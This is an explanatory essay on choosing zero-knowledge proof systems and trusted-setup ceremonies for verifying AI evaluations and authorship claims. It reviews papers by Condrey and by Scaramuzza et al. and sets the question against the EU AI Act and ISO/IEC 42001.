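The EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity encourages member states to build zero-knowledge proofs into their identity wallets. This appears in a recital, which explains the law's purpose but isn't binding. The recital doesn't name a proof system or mention trusted setups, so under this regulation a country could choose a system with or without a trusted setup.

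### The case for Groth16: proving human authorship

*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) gives one of the clearest recent arguments for accepting a trusted setup. Its system, ZK-PoP, is for writers who want to show that a person, not a language model, composed a text. Software on the writer's computer records typing rhythms and edits. Because these can reveal illnesses such as Parkinson's disease, the writer sends a proof instead of the data. The proof shows that the rhythms fall within the normal human range, that the edits follow one another plausibly, and that a deliberately slow chain of hashes ran alongside, so nobody could have produced the record in a few seconds.

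The verifier is a publisher, journal or university that may receive thousands of texts a day. Condrey chose Groth16 because its proofs are 256 bytes long and take 8.2 milliseconds to check, compared with about 500 bytes and 25 milliseconds for PLONK and 50 to 100 kilobytes for a STARK. Making the proofs for an hour of writing takes 23.4 seconds on a laptop.

The difference in size matters more here than for a regulator, because the software makes a new proof every 30 seconds. An hour of writing produces 120 proofs, which come to 31 KB with Groth16 and 6 to 12 MB with STARKs. For 5,000 texts a day, the publisher would receive about 150 MB or 30 to 60 GB. (A designer could merge the 120 STARKs into one, but the writer's laptop would have to do the extra work.)

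Condrey accepts the trusted setup because the circuit depends on statistics about how people type, which researchers revise only every few years. All users can share one ceremony, so the burden per person is tiny. Condrey says PLONK would be the better choice if circuits had to change often.

This reasoning is sound, but the circuit may have to change sooner than Condrey expects. The designer could make the typing statistics public inputs, so that revising them wouldn't require a new setup. Attackers are more likely to force a change. Condrey's analysis found that an attacker who knows the circuit can imitate human typing too well, and the remedy adds about 3,500 equations. Each such repair produces a new circuit, which requires a new second phase of the setup. If people find better imitations every few months, the verifier will need new ceremonies about as often.

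The choice of curve is also harder to defend since the December warnings. Condrey picked BN254 for its speed and software support, and considered its roughly 100 bits of security sufficient for the medium term. Condrey describes a move to BLS12-381 as mechanical because the protocol stays the same, but it would require a completely new setup ceremony, since every point in the existing reference string lies on BN254.

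No proof system can establish whether the typing data is genuine, because the data comes from the writer's own computer and the writer has a reason to fake it. A proof shows only that the data looks human.

### When the test changes every month

A regulator of AI can't count on the stable circuits that make Groth16 attractive for authorship. Suppose five developers use five different architectures, and the regulator improves its grading program every month. The regulator would then need 60 circuits a year, each with its own second phase of trusted setup. If each phase had ten contributors who needed 14 hours apiece, as contributors to DeGate's ceremony did, it would take almost six days, and running all 60 one after another would take 350 days.

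The organisers could run several ceremonies at once, but they can't reduce the number of secrets. With ten contributors to each of 60 ceremonies a year, there are 600 shares. Each ceremony needs at least one contributor who deletes their share, and people get careless with tasks they repeat every week. Urgent fixes are harder still. If somebody finds that the grader misses a whole class of harmful answers, the regulator must wait for a ceremony or keep using a test it knows is faulty.

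The regulator can avoid many of these changes by moving things out of the circuit:

- If the grader is itself a neural network, its weights can be an input, with a public commitment to them. The regulator can then retrain the grader without changing the circuit.
- A circuit for 10,000 prompts can also handle a shorter test if the regulator fills the empty places with harmless dummy prompts.
- The developer can send a wrapped proof, whose ceremony covers only the circuit that checks STARKs.

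A new architecture still requires a new circuit unless the developer uses a virtual machine or a wrapper. Architectures change with nearly every generation of models, and developers often treat the details as trade secrets, so a regulator couldn't prepare the setup far in advance.

Groth16 therefore suits an AI claim best when the computation is small and unlikely to change. For example, to check that a model's training stayed within a fixed compute limit, the circuit only has to add up signed meter readings, so it could stay the same for years while the models change. If the circuit has to run the model, Condrey's own argument is a reason not to use Groth16.

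### Five selection criteria

Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, looked for properties that a proof system should have if people are to use it for checking AI. Their search found 1,427 papers. They screened these by title, abstract and full text until 30 remained, and scored the 30 for quality. They arrived at five criteria:

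1. Non-interactivity, so that one message convinces anybody.
2. A transparent setup.
3. Standard representations, meaning that the system accepts circuits in a common form.
4. Succinctness.
5. Post-quantum security.

Groth16 meets three of the survey's five criteria. It fails the other two because it needs a trusted setup and is not secure against quantum computers. zk-STARKs meet all five, though their proofs are short only relative to the computation being proved. The survey's last criterion looks well chosen given the warnings about BN254 since its publication in May 2025.

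Transparency and post-quantum security are worth listing separately. Bulletproofs, a proof system that Condrey uses alongside Groth16, needs no trusted setup but relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer could break it. A regulator that asks only whether a system needs a trusted setup might choose one whose proofs lose their value within ten years.

The criteria work less well as a checklist. They assume the setup is equally trustworthy for every verifier, but a regulator that contributed its own share to both phases has much less to fear than a foreign court. They also come from the academic literature on proof systems, and a regulator would have other concerns. Sable does well on all five criteria, but using it on a secret model would eventually reveal the weights. FlashProve also does well, but its looser policy would let a developer choose among acceptable words. The criteria cover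 neither problem. A regulator should at least also ask whether the proof hides the witness, how many bits of security the designers have proven, and how closely the circuit matches the deployed model.

The five factors also leave out proving time, which has influenced the choice of proof system for large models more than any of them. Developers couldn't use a system that took 14 hours to prove a thousand tokens, whether its setup was trusted or transparent.

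The second half of the survey reviews existing applications and finds that most research deals with inference, while few researchers have worked on proofs about training or data preparation. That leaves a gap for regulators, since many proposed rules concern how much computing a developer used or which data it trained on.

### What the law asks for

As of December 2026, no AI law, technical standard or major auditor is known to require a zero-knowledge proof, let alone one with a particular kind of setup. Scaramuzza and his co-authors cite the EU's AI Act as a reason to develop such proofs, because it requires evidence that others can audit. But the Act requires this evidence in the form of technical documentation, records, risk management and tests. A developer could include a proof in its documentation, but officials would not have to give it more weight than an ordinary test report.

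The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model more directly, by requesting access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can then send its own prompts and count the harmful answers. A proof would still help it confirm that the model behind the interface is the one the developer committed to, which is the use Anthropic's team emphasises for outside evaluators.

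ISO/IEC 42001, the main voluntary standard for managing AI, covers how a company organises its work. To certify a company, an auditor examines its policies and responsibilities but doesn't verify individual computations.

Proofs would add the most where nobody has a right of access, as between the three rival states. With no existing law to use as a model, the parties to an agreement between those states would have to specify the proof system in it themselves, including the circuit, the hash function or curve, the security level, and who may contribute to any setup.
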